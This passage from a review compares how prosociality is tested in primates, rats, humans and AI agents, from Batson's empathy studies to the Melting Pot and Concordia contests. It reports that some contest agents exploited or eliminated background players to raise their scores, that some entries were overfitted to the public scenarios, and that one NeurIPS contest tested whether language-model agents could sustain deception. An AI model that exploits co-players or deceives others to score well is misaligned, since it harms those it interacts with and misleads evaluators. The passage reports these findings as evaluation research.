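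Failing the choice test does not prove indifference. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* discusses a version in which five-year-old children did not choose prosocially, seven-year-olds did so only when their own reward was the better one, and adults did so regardless. Few people would conclude that five-year-olds are indifferent to others. The test requires attention, and a child looking at her own reward may overlook someone else's.

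### Feeding the group without being asked

In both kinds of test, an experimenter pairs the subjects, often after separating them from their companions. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, instead tested whole groups in their usual surroundings. They used the same apparatus for 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich.

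The apparatus was a board on sloping rails outside the cage, with a handle at one end and a food bowl at the other. An animal that pulled the handle brought the food within a companion's reach, but the bowl was too far from the handle for the animal to reach it too. The board slid back as soon as the animal let go, so to feed a companion it had to leave the place nearest the food, pull the handle and hold it. Before the test, the animals learned to use the board to feed themselves, with the bowl next to the handle.

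Burkart and colleagues alternated five test sessions of 70 trials with five control sessions in which the bowl was empty. In the control trials, the experimenter still called for attention and touched the bowl with a stick, so an animal that pulled for fun should have pulled then too. The researchers measured prosociality in the last two test sessions, after the animals had had plenty of time to learn that pulling brought them nothing. They counted only food provided by individuals that pulled significantly more often in test sessions than in control sessions.

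Groups that were still delivering food in more than 40 per cent of trials faced a further control. The experimenters put a fine grid in front of the bowl, so that everyone could see and smell the food but nobody could take it. If the sight of food was triggering the pulling, it should have continued at the same rate. If the animals were pulling to feed others, it should have declined as they discovered that no food was getting through. (The children had a modified version of this phase.)

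Animals delivered more food to others in species where individuals other than the mother do more of the infant care. Among the lion tamarins, small monkeys with extensive shared care, food reached another animal in 98.6 per cent of trials in the last regular session. Burkart and colleagues compared shared care with several other explanations, using a statistical score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. The next best single explanation, pair bonding, scored 16 points worse, and a gap of 10 usually means the weaker model has very little support. Human children's results fell close to the line predicted from the other species.

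Cooperative hunting, the most interesting comparison for agents that train together, did not predict how much food a species gave away. Only two of the nonhuman species counted as cooperative hunters, so this is a weak test of the idea that joint foraging produces general prosociality. Shared infant care is also a form of cooperation, but it requires carers to notice when someone else could use food or help, often without being asked. Pushing a gate in time with a partner gives an agent no practice at noticing this. The demands of a joint task may therefore matter, as well as how much the participants need each other.

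The comparison is limited because 11 of the 15 species, including chimpanzees, were represented by a single group, so an unusually generous or stingy group could make its whole species look unusual. Burkart and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on one test of prosociality. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) later gave 13 bonobos two food-provisioning tests and found no prosociality in either. In other experiments, however, bonobos had been willing to open doors so that companions could share their food. Tennie and colleagues note that the results for monkeys with shared infant care have not replicated consistently either.

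### Freeing a trapped companion

Helping sometimes rewards the helper in a way the experimenter did not intend. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason put a rat in an arena where its cage-mate was shut in a narrow tube whose door only the free rat could open. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door reliably, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions where the tube was empty or held a toy rat.

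A rat that frees a trapped cage-mate also gains company, so it may be opening the door for contact rather than to help. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues addressed this by having the door open into a separate compartment, and the rats kept opening it. In *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, Silberberg and colleagues (2014) objected that the rats might have learned to open the door for contact and kept doing so out of habit after contact became impossible. In their own experiments, the prospect of contact strongly affected door-opening, and rats that had never gained company by opening the door did not readily learn to open it.

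Later work makes it hard to explain all of the rats' helping as a desire for company. In *Rats display empathic behavior independent of the opportunity for social interaction* (2020), Cox and Reichel found that rats learned to release a companion from a pool of water even when they could not join it afterwards. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety. The rats stopped freeing their cage-mates but still opened a similar tube to get chocolate, so they were still able to open the door. Their helping seems to have depended on being upset, but it is unclear whether they acted to end the other rat's distress or their own.

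### Concern for the victim or relief from distress

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues had 44 women students watch what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was plainly suffering, and after two rounds the experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

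The experiment varied how similar Elaine seemed to the observers and how easily they could leave. Some observers had read a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine shared their values and interests, which was meant to increase their empathy for her, and others had read one suggesting that she was very different. Some could leave after the first two rounds, but others expected to watch all ten if they didn't trade places with her. An observer who mainly wants to stop feeling upset should take the shocks only when leaving is difficult, while one who wants Elaine's suffering to end should help in either case, because it continues after the observer leaves. Each group had 11 women, and the percentages who volunteered were as follows.

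| | Elaine seemed similar | Elaine seemed different |
|---|---|---|
| Observer could leave after two rounds | 91% | 18% |
| Observer had to watch all ten | 82% | 64% |

When Elaine seemed different, most observers left if they could, which suggests that much of their helping was for their own relief. When she seemed similar, making it easy to leave did not reduce helping. The groups were very small, but Batson and his colleagues later found the same pattern with other victims and ways of producing empathy.

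One objection is that people who feel strong empathy may expect to keep worrying about Elaine after they leave, so taking the shocks would still be the surest way to feel better. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, tested this by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt empathy still tended to help. People may also help to avoid guilt or to enjoy having done good, and Batson's group designed separate experiments to test these motives. In one, people who felt empathy were about as pleased when the victim's troubles ended by other means as when they had ended them personally, which is hard to explain if they wanted the satisfaction of being the helper.

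Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) raised a different objection in *Reinterpreting the empathy-altruism relationship*. They proposed that empathy makes people see more of themselves in the other person, so that helping the other is partly helping oneself. In their studies, a measure of this sense of oneness predicted willingness to help, and empathy added little to the prediction once they controlled for oneness. Batson and colleagues replied with experiments in which oneness did not explain the effect of empathy. The dispute is partly about what counts as a self, but a similar problem arises in practice with agents that share a reward. Before measuring w, a tester has to give such an agent two payoffs that it can tell apart.

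The experiments have made the simplest forms of the relief explanation much less plausible for people who feel empathy, but they have not excluded every self-interested motive. Experimenters also induced that empathy for a particular person at a particular time, so the results don't show whether working with others makes someone more generous in general.

### Does working together carry over to other situations?

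The broadest evidence on this comes from comparing societies. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, organised experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The main one was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the proposal or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

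Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, whose families are largely self-sufficient, made some of the lowest offers. The highest came from Lamalera in Indonesia, where people hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by elaborate rules. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people gained more from cooperating outside the family and traded more in markets. These two factors accounted for a substantial part of the differences between groups.

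Ultimatum game offers were higher in societies where people cooperate more, as one would expect if needing others made people generous, but these offers are a poor measure of concern for others. A completely selfish player may offer half for fear of rejection. Players also seem to have treated the game like a situation they already knew. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes rejected offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver. The comparison may therefore show that people who cooperate a lot have strong rules about sharing, which they apply to an unfamiliar game. Individual differences in wealth and demographic background did not consistently predict offers, which also suggests that offers reflect shared customs. Since nobody assigned people to societies, a third factor could have produced both the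 cooperation and the offers.

In a laboratory, researchers can assign people at random. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different chances of another round. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, the expected number of rounds is

1 / (1 − δ).

In one condition, the probability δ of another round was 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average and players could benefit from cooperating. In the other, δ was 1/8, so most games ended after one round and defection was the better strategy. Everyone then played one-shot games with strangers, including the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum with another.

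People who had first played the long games were more generous in the one-shot games, even though nobody could reward them for it, and more willing to punish selfishness. A habit that began as good strategy carried over to situations where it no longer benefited them, much as the agents in the previous section kept collecting keys they could not use. The effect was stronger in people who tended to rely on intuition. Comparing the two groups does not by itself show how much the long games increased generosity and how much the short ones reduced it.

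The carry-over may also be brief. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games Played in the Laboratory* (2018), Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand moved people from long games to short ones and found that the extra cooperation lasted only for the first few games. The broader theory behind *Habits of Virtue* is that people cooperate by intuition because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, but a prominent attempt to replicate evidence for it failed. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people contributed more to a group when they had to decide quickly. When 21 laboratories repeated one of those experiments for a 2017 report, time pressure made practically no difference once the analysis included all participants. This weakens the proposed explanation for the spillover result but doesn't refute the result itself, which came from a different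 design.

A third approach is to look for a stable trait. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, collected decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who gave more in one cooperation game tended to give more in others, and their choices correlated strongly with those they made when they played again an average of 124 days later. Choices in the games also correlated with helping in a separate task where helping took real effort. Willingness to punish people who broke the rules did not correlate with these cooperative behaviors, so a measure of prosociality should not include it.

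Other species may not show the same consistency. Rosati and colleagues (2018) gave 40 chimpanzees several tests, including donating food and helping someone reach an object, and found that a chimpanzee's performance on one test did not predict its performance on another. The same may be true of artificial agents. Even in people, the correlations between tests don't show that working together produced the trait.

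### Controls for tests of trained agents

Most of these controls are easier to apply to a program than to an animal, because the tester can restart the same agent from the same state and change one thing. The table shows these controls adapted for an agent that has already passed through the gate and can hold it open for its partner, though doing so leaves it somewhat worse off.

| Control | Version at the gate | Explanation it tests |
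|---|---|---|
| Remove the need | The partner is nearby but has no use for the other side | A habit of holding the gate whenever a partner is near |
| Remove the recipient | Nobody is there, or an inert object takes the partner's place | An attraction to the gate itself |
| Block the benefit | A second barrier visibly stops the partner from getting through | A response to the sight of a waiting partner |
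| Reverse the effect | Holding the gate now keeps the partner out | A preference for the action, whatever its result |
| Equalise the attractions | Both choices leave equally many valuable objects in view | An attraction to whichever side has more |
| Prevent contact | The partner goes somewhere the agent can never follow | A preference for company, or hope of later help |
| Offer an escape | The agent can leave or stop observing the partner for free | Relief from an unwelcome signal |
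| Let the agent benefit | The same action opens the way to the agent's own reward | Failure to understand what the action does |

An agent may need some experience with a new apparatus before testers can interpret its behaviour. The primates facing the grid had to discover that nobody was getting the food, and Tennie's chimpanzees did not understand the peg until they had used it themselves. But if an artificial agent learns by trial and error during the test, the rewards it receives could change the preferences being measured. One solution is to teach the mechanics separately, with no partner present, and then stop all learning before the social trials begin. Some agents should be trained with the action reversed, as in the peg experiment, so that testers can distinguish helping from a habit learned in training.

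Testers should vary the order of conditions between agents, or at least clear each agent's memory between trials, to avoid the problem Tomasello saw in the token experiment. They should also count each trained network as one subject, however many episodes it runs. Burkart and colleagues had data from thousands of trials but treated the group or species as the unit of comparison, because trials within a group are not independent. A million episodes from one network can measure that network's behaviour very precisely, but they are evidence about only one product of training. To find out what team training tends to produce, testers have to repeat the training from different random starting points and test each resulting agent.

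## Held-out scenarios with unfamiliar co-players

Two agents trained only with each other may fail with anyone else, because each has learned one partner's habits. A general tendency to help should persist with new partners, so researchers also test trained agents with co-players they did not meet in training. The best-developed collection of such tests is Melting Pot, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Melting Pot allows designers to train their agents however they like, except on the test scenarios (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*).

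### How Melting Pot works

Each test scenario combines a substrate (an environment and its rules, without the players) with a background population (the co-players that the evaluator supplies). The designers first train a group of agents, with unlimited access to the substrate. In the 2021 experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps, always with others from its own group. After training, the agents' networks no longer change, but the agents keep a short-term memory, so they can still react to what a stranger does during an episode.

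The evaluator next puts some of these agents, called the focal agents, into the substrate and fills the remaining places with background players they have never met. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. With m focal agents whose expected total rewards are R₁ to Rₘ, this focal per-capita return is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m.

Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car company to explain how they chose the numbers of focal agents and background players. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they have to drive well in both cases. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background players, and the question is usually whether their way of cooperating still works with a few unfamiliar players present. In visitor mode, the focal agents are in the minority and often have to notice the local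 conventions and follow them. Another mode uses only copies of one agent, which exposes agents that rely on others to do the unpleasant work.

Because rewards differ between games, Leibo and colleagues rescale them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own reward.

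### A suspicious stranger at the river

Clean Up is a game for seven players. Apples grow in an orchard near a river, and each apple a player collects is worth one point. Pollution steadily builds up in the river, which slows apple growth and eventually stops it. A player can clean away a little pollution at a time but must leave the orchard to do so, so in the short run each player does best by collecting apples while others clean.

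In one resident-mode scenario, six focal agents share the river with a single background player. This stranger cleans only while at least two others are cleaning, and otherwise it tries to eat. Two cleaners are usually the most efficient number, so the focal agents may have learned to go back to the orchard whenever they see more than two at the river. If two focal agents are cleaning and the stranger joins them, this habit makes one of the focal agents leave. The stranger then sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, and the last agent cannot keep the river clean alone. The group does better if it notices how the stranger behaves and accepts three cleaners.

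Leibo and colleagues built conditional players by a method they call the puppet. They trained a network to pursue simple goals, giving it the current goal as an extra input and rewarding it for following that goal. They switched the goal at random intervals during training. A short hand-written program then chose the network's goal based on what was happening in the game, such as whether other players were cleaning. The program had direct access to information about the game that the focal agents had to work out from images. Finally, the researchers ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other players and rejected it if it did not behave as trained.

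Suppose four of the focal agents collect 120 apples each while the two cleaners collect 30 each. The score is (4 × 120 + 2 × 30) / 6 = 90, the same as if all six took turns at the river and collected 90 apples each. The stranger's apples don't count. In resident mode, then, the score can reflect what one focal agent does for the others, but it trained with them.

### When generosity lowers the score

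Leibo and colleagues trained some populations on individual reward and others, which they call prosocial, on the average reward of the whole group. In Clean Up, only the prosocial populations learned to do significantly better than random. Over the whole suite, however, they scored lower than the populations trained on individual reward.

One reason is that when everyone receives the same reward, it is harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and some agents end up doing very little. Another reason is that the prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training. In Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation pays best but leaves a player with nothing if the partner does not join in, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. Among strangers they fell closer to the random agent's level, because players that defected could exploit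 them. An agent can therefore score low because it trusts others too much, even if it is concerned for them.

When a single focal agent visits a group of strangers, the score is that agent's own reward. Giving weight to the strangers' welfare cannot raise the score above what the best selfish policy would earn, and in some scenarios would lower it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite from 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. One of the new games, Coins, has two players, each with its own colour. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

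In one Coins scenario, the background player collects only coins of its own colour, whatever the focal agent does, so the focal agent scores highest by taking every coin. Taking one of the partner's coins gives the focal agent 1 point and loses the partner 2. If the focal agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of w, the coin is worth 1 − 2w to it, and it leaves the coin alone if w is above 1/2. If the partner would otherwise have picked up the coin, the partner is 3 points worse off and the threshold falls to 1/3. An agent with enough concern to spare its partner would therefore score lower than an indifferent one.

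In another Coins scenario, if the focal agent takes a single coin of its partner's colour, the partner retaliates by collecting coins of both colours for the next 100 steps. A selfish agent that understands this leaves the partner's coins alone. Comparing the two scenarios could help to separate the investing agent, which looks after a partner for later returns, from the concerned agent, which would spare both partners. But the two partners behave identically until the first theft, so a cautious selfish agent might never find out which one it has. Each agent also receives only its own reward, so it could take the coins without having learned that this lowers its partner's reward.

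None of the populations trained by Agapiou and colleagues learned to cooperate in Coins. Their rescaled scores still look good because the random agent does so badly in this game that all the other agents end up near the top of the scale.

An agent that lives off generous co-players may still care about their welfare. In one Clean Up scenario, three visitors join four background players that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The visitors score highest by eating and leaving the cleaning to the background players, but Agapiou and colleagues note that this also maximizes the group's total. In Chicken, two doves get 3 points each, while a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 and leaves the dove with 2. A visitor to a population of doves therefore scores best by playing hawk. In a single encounter, a visitor that valued the dove's points as much as its own would also play hawk, because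 the pair gets 7 points instead of 6. Hawk remains the better choice unless the visitor values the dove's points at least twice as much as its own. To tell concern from indifference, a tester needs scenarios like Coins, where the selfish choice gains the agent less than its partner loses.

### Counting the strangers' rewards

A simple remedy is to record the background players' rewards as well. Leibo and colleagues proposed this as a secondary measure, because agents that harm background players might also harm people. They reported results for it in an appendix, but left out purely competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and resident-mode scenarios, which contain few strangers.

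On average, the background players earned more with prosocial populations than with selfish ones. The exceptions were the games about cooking and chemical reactions, because the prosocial agents had failed to learn their part in them. In Chicken, the prosocial agents greatly increased the background players' average reward but made their rewards slightly less equal, probably because not every background player could find a generous agent to play with.

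Of the Melting Pot results, this one comes closest to showing that the effects of team training carry over to strangers. The prosocial agents trained on their own group's rewards, yet players outside the group also benefited. Concern for those players is one possible explanation, but so is habit, since an agent that has learned to clean the river will benefit whoever is in the orchard. The comparison also used only one training run for each algorithm in each game.

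A selfish agent can also benefit strangers if it cleans the river to get apples for itself. To learn about w, a tester could keep the focal agent out of the orchard and give it a small reward for staying away from the river. If the agent still cleaned when strangers were waiting for apples, but stopped when no one was in the orchard, the points it gave up would set a lower bound on its concern for them. The tester would also have to decide what counts as a benefit, because Clean Up awards a point for eating an apple, but the altruistic background players mainly try to clean and seldom eat the apples that grow as a result.

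### The 2023 contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe a competition with more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. They define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many other agents. But they ranked the teams by focal per-capita return. To connect the two, they chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare, but a high score does not show that a team's agents promoted it.

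The contest used four games, including Clean Up. Teams first developed their agents on 22 public scenarios, where they could study the background players. For ten days they could then submit agents to 12 held-out scenarios and adjust them based on the scores. The organisers ranked the final entries from 23 teams by running each for 80 episodes on 51 held-out scenarios. These included the 12 practice scenarios, so about a quarter of the final test was not entirely new to the teams, although they had never seen the code for its background players.

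Eight of the 23 teams beat the best earlier baseline population. Their methods ranged from reinforcement learning to hard-coded rules, which were feasible because the teams knew the games in advance and only the co-players were new. An agent following rules written for a particular orchard and river can do well with strangers there without having any tendency to help elsewhere. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the high score* that top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not require prosocial abilities.

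### Language-model agents behind a veil of ignorance

The Concordia Contest of 2024 tested language-model agents in a similar way, but with text instead of images. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* compares its simulated worlds to tabletop role-playing games. Players state what they are trying to do, and a game master program decides what happens and tells each player what they observe.

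Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, set out to measure how well agents cope with both unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar co-players, whereas Melting Pot varies only the co-players. In the Concordia Contest, teams developed agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 held-out ones that changed the time, place and number of players. The teams therefore had to design an agent without knowing what situation it would face or with whom. Smith and colleagues call this a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing a society's rules without knowing one's own position in it. The held-out scenarios used resident and visitor modes, and the best entries later also played one another.

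All the scenarios came from five substrates. In Pub Coordination, friends with different tastes try to meet at the same pub, which may unexpectedly be closed. In Haggling, merchants bargain over prices. In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike. In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must also satisfy their own villagers. In Reality Show, contestants talk to each other and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

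The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google. The teams wrote the software around it, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what text the model received. Using one model kept the contest affordable and stopped richer teams from winning by paying for a better one. It also limits the results to what 25 designs could achieve with a single model that is now far behind the leading ones.

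The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest (0) to the highest (1) score theoretically possible in each scenario. Results varied widely between scenarios, and the average in one was close to 0.9. Only five agents clearly outperformed a baseline that Smith and colleagues call the rational agent, while most did about as well or significantly worse. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been overfitted to the public scenarios. If so, a fairly modest change was enough to expose the problem, since the held-out scenarios were variations on the same five substrates.

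Before the contest began, the organisers tagged each substrate with the abilities they thought it would require, so they could not choose tags to fit the results. The tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score. With so few substrates, the separate effects are hard to interpret. For instance, every substrate except Haggling had the persuasion tag, so the tag's apparent effect could partly reflect Haggling being easier. None of the tags was for concern about others or for giving something up without getting anything in return.

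That omission follows from what the contest was designed to measure. Smith and colleagues wanted most scenarios to be "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that an agent can achieve its goal only by finding gains it shares with others. Their protocol bases the score on how many players end up cooperating. Suppose a merchant can supply fruit for 2 coins and a customer would pay up to 5. Any price in between leaves both better off, so even a merchant that doesn't care about the customer's welfare has a reason to make a deal. In the simple model with w, a merchant that gave the customer's payoff a weight of 0.9 would still hold out for the highest price it could get, because a coin left with the customer would be worth only 0.9 of a coin to the merchant.

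A high score in the contest therefore shows social competence under interdependence, meaning that the agent can recognise an opportunity for mutual gain, persuade others to pursue it and keep its side of the agreement. Some held-out scenarios included uncooperative co-players, but these tested whether the agents could protect themselves. The organisers had also told the teams that they wanted agents that found and carried out cooperative strategies, and teams could write this aim into the model's instructions. A successful agent might therefore be the role-following kind, which cooperates because its instructions tell it to.

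Low scores are also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues describe agents that made selfish decisions, but also agents that got distracted or lost track of their goals, often because of weaknesses in the language model. Sometimes the model produced no meaningful output. In *MindGames* (2026), organisers and participants describe a related competition at NeurIPS 2025 that focused even more on skill. It tested whether language-model agents could infer what others believed, predict their moves over repeated play, cooperate when players knew different things, and keep up a deception.

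### Coordinating with a new partner

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practising together first. Much of the research uses versions of Overcooked, a cooking game in which both players receive the same reward for each soup they serve. Because the reward is shared, we can learn almost nothing about w from an agent's success, as in the gate example. Changing the partner does not help, because both players still receive the same reward even if the new partner puts the plates somewhere unexpected or uses a different door.

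Agapiou and colleagues tested agents with several kinds of cooking partner, including a skilled chef, the same chef from earlier in its training, and a player that never moved. In some of the tests with competent partners, an agent acting at random did better than every trained population, because it tended to stay out of the chef's way while the trained agents interfered. The trained populations were very poor cooks, and they had trained without the extra rewards for intermediate steps that researchers normally use in this game. Still, the result shows that an agent can do well with a partner without having any goodwill towards it.

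Varying the training is one way to make coordination more general. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied this in four games, including Overcooked and a harvesting game in which greedy players can destroy the apples everyone depends on. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 automatically generated levels, with ten training runs for each number, and tested them on 100 new levels. In all four games, agents trained on more levels did better on the new ones, though they often did slightly worse on the levels they had practised.

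McKee and colleagues also varied the number of agents that trained together, from one to eight, or up to 16 in a capture-the-flag game. To check whether larger groups were more diverse, they estimated how likely two randomly chosen members were to act differently in the same situation. This measure is 0 if all members always do the same thing and 1 if no two ever do. Larger groups tended to be more diverse, but training with more diverse co-players improved performance in only some of the games.

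An agent that coordinates with many partners in many kitchens has some of the breadth that prosociality requires. But in a shared-reward game, even an agent trained with hundreds of partners learns only to handle their different habits. It never has to choose between a partner's interests and its own.

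## Separating willingness to help from competence

An agent that fails to help its partner may be unwilling, or it may not know how. In the simplest model, the two multiply:

chance of helping = chance of being able to help × chance of choosing to help when able.

An agent that helps in 45 per cent of trials may be unwilling to help in the rest, or it may be willing but unable. To tell which, a tester needs results from situations in which either willingness or ability changes while the other stays the same. Researchers have looked for such situations among the many scenarios of a finished contest, and have also created them by having software do part of the agents' work.

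### Working backwards from scores to abilities

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, developed the statistical approach for agents that work alone. In one example, an agent must find a reward hidden behind one of three walls. It needs to understand that the reward still exists when out of sight, remember which wall hides it, and find its way there. A single failure could come from a lack of any of these abilities. But if the agent does well on other tasks that are hard to navigate or require a lot of memory, the problem is probably its understanding of hidden objects.

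A Measurement Layout quantifies this kind of reasoning. The investigator labels each task with its demands and writes equations that predict an agent's score from those demands and the agent's unknown abilities. Bayesian statistics then gives the range of abilities that would make the observed scores likely. Burden and colleagues tried this on 68 entrants in a contest where agents searched a simulated arena for rewards. From 69 tasks, they estimated each entrant's ability to navigate and to see. They multiplied the two abilities because navigation skill doesn't help an agent that can't see where the reward is.

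They also estimated whether each entrant favoured the left or the right, and classed this as a bias rather than an ability. Their bias category covers preferences as well as limitations, so it would also include the other-regarding weight, w, which describes an agent's preferences.

### Seven demands in Melting Pot

Tešić and colleagues fitted a Measurement Layout to each entry in the 2023 Melting Pot contest. The organisers had tagged each of the 51 held-out scenarios with the social demands they thought it made. The analysis used seven of these demands: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, prosocial newcomers, and playing as a visitor.

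Every entry has a base chance, ρ, and seven abilities, θ₁ to θ₇, all between 0 and 1. For each demand, the entry's chance of coping is ρ if the scenario lacks that demand and θ if the scenario has it. The expected score, Λ, is the product of all seven terms:

Λ = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇, where λⱼ is ρ if demand j is absent and θⱼ if it is present.

Multiplying means that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. The score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over five episodes, follows a Beta distribution with mean Λ, a standard choice for random quantities in that range. Its parameters are Λν and (1 − Λ)ν, where a larger ν means less scatter.

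Take an invented agent A with a ρ of 0.90 and abilities of 0.6 in reciprocity and 0.5 in forgiveness. In a scenario with no demands, it expects 0.90⁷, or about 0.48. In one that demands both reciprocity and forgiveness, it expects

0.90⁵ × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18.

Agent B has a ρ of 0.95 but only 0.4 in each ability. Its expected score is about 0.70 (0.95⁷) in scenarios that make no demands and about 0.12 (0.95⁵ × 0.4 × 0.4) in scenarios that make both. If 80 per cent of the scenarios make no demands and the rest make both, B averages 0.58 and A averages 0.42. B wins the contest easily, although A does better in the scenarios that call for cooperation.

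Something similar happened among the real entries. An entry from Team 1, the top scorer, had an estimated base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416, while one from Team 4 had 0.806 and 0.834. With these estimates, the equation gives Team 1 a higher expected score than Team 4 when a scenario makes no demands (0.29 compared with 0.22), but a lower one when it demands only reciprocity (0.14 compared with 0.23). Team 1 had the higher ability as a visitor, at 0.974 compared with 0.518.

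In general, Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances (ρ), while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. They suggest that several leading teams may have concentrated on scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage. Part of the pattern may come from how scores are calculated. Many of the demands appear in only a few scenarios, while ρ contributes to nearly every score, so an entry could hardly have come near the top without a high ρ. General skill at collecting rewards would also produce a high ρ, even if teams had not deliberately concentrated on those scenarios.

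### An ability is not a motive

In this analysis, an entry's ability at reciprocity means whatever raises the focal agents' own reward in scenarios tagged for reciprocity, regardless of the background players' rewards. In the Clean Up and Chicken scenarios, a visitor can sometimes score highest by exploiting generous background players, so Team 1's 0.974 could reflect skill at fitting in, exploiting others, or both.

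Exploitation is a serious possibility. In the organisers' own review, Trivedi and colleagues found that teams whose focal agents earned a lot often left the background players with poor returns, and that the problem was worst among entries with hand-written rules. The winning entry was one of these, with a separate policy for each of the four games that its programmers adjusted according to its scores. They also gave it a way to tell its own teammates from the background players, which the organisers had not foreseen because they had been thinking of agents that learn.

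In one video of a territory game, two focal agents eliminate the only background player and then share the land peacefully. Both their teamwork and the harm to the background player raise their score. An ability estimated from such episodes could be high even though the agents treated one player as an obstacle.

A Measurement Layout could come closer to measuring motive with different tasks. Suppose an agent opens a door in 90 per cent of trials when its own food is behind it, but in 45 per cent when only its partner's food is there. If the door is equally hard to open in both cases, the agent chooses to open it for its partner about half the time. The task labels would have to describe how much the partner gains and how much the agent gives up, so that the analysis could estimate w alongside the skills. The contest's labels describe social skills instead, so more data from those scenarios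 would not provide this estimate.

The results are rough even as estimates of ability. Some of the original 16 tags always appeared together. For example, partner choice, time pressure and ostracism were present in exactly the same scenarios, so an apparent ability to handle time pressure could equally be an ability to choose partners. Tešić and colleagues removed three such duplicates and six other tags that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a task harder. Each remaining tag is either present or absent, so a scenario that needs a little forgiveness counts the same as one that needs a great deal.

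The estimates for the rarer demands are very uncertain. The entries from Teams 1 and 4 clearly differ in estimated reciprocity, but their likely ranges for teaching overlap (0.61 to 0.93 for Team 1 and 0.51 to 0.77 for Team 4). Overall, the entries did not differ significantly in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure.

Tešić and colleagues also interpret only the profiles of entries for which the statistical model explained more than a quarter of the variation in held-out scores. Each scenario supplied up to 16 five-episode scores, so many of the held-out scores probably came from scenarios also used to fit the model, which would make them easier to predict than scores from new scenarios. The analysis did not account for which game the agents were playing. The top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others, so an apparent difference in reciprocity may partly be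 a difference in skill at a particular game.

### When sharing costs nothing

An experimenter can avoid some of this guesswork by controlling which decisions the agents make. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, did so with language models in a simulated company. Ten agents, all running on the same model, worked for 20 rounds. Between them they held 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and budgets. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. When an agent submitted a finished task, it earned $10,000 and received a new one.

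A public directory listed which agents held which pieces. On its turn, an agent could request and send any number of pieces and submit whatever it had finished. An agent that sent a piece kept a copy. An agent could also send a false value, which would reduce the recipient's revenue but not its own.

The instructions told every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others. If agent i submits nᵢ tasks, its own revenue is

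Rᵢ = 10,000 × nᵢ,

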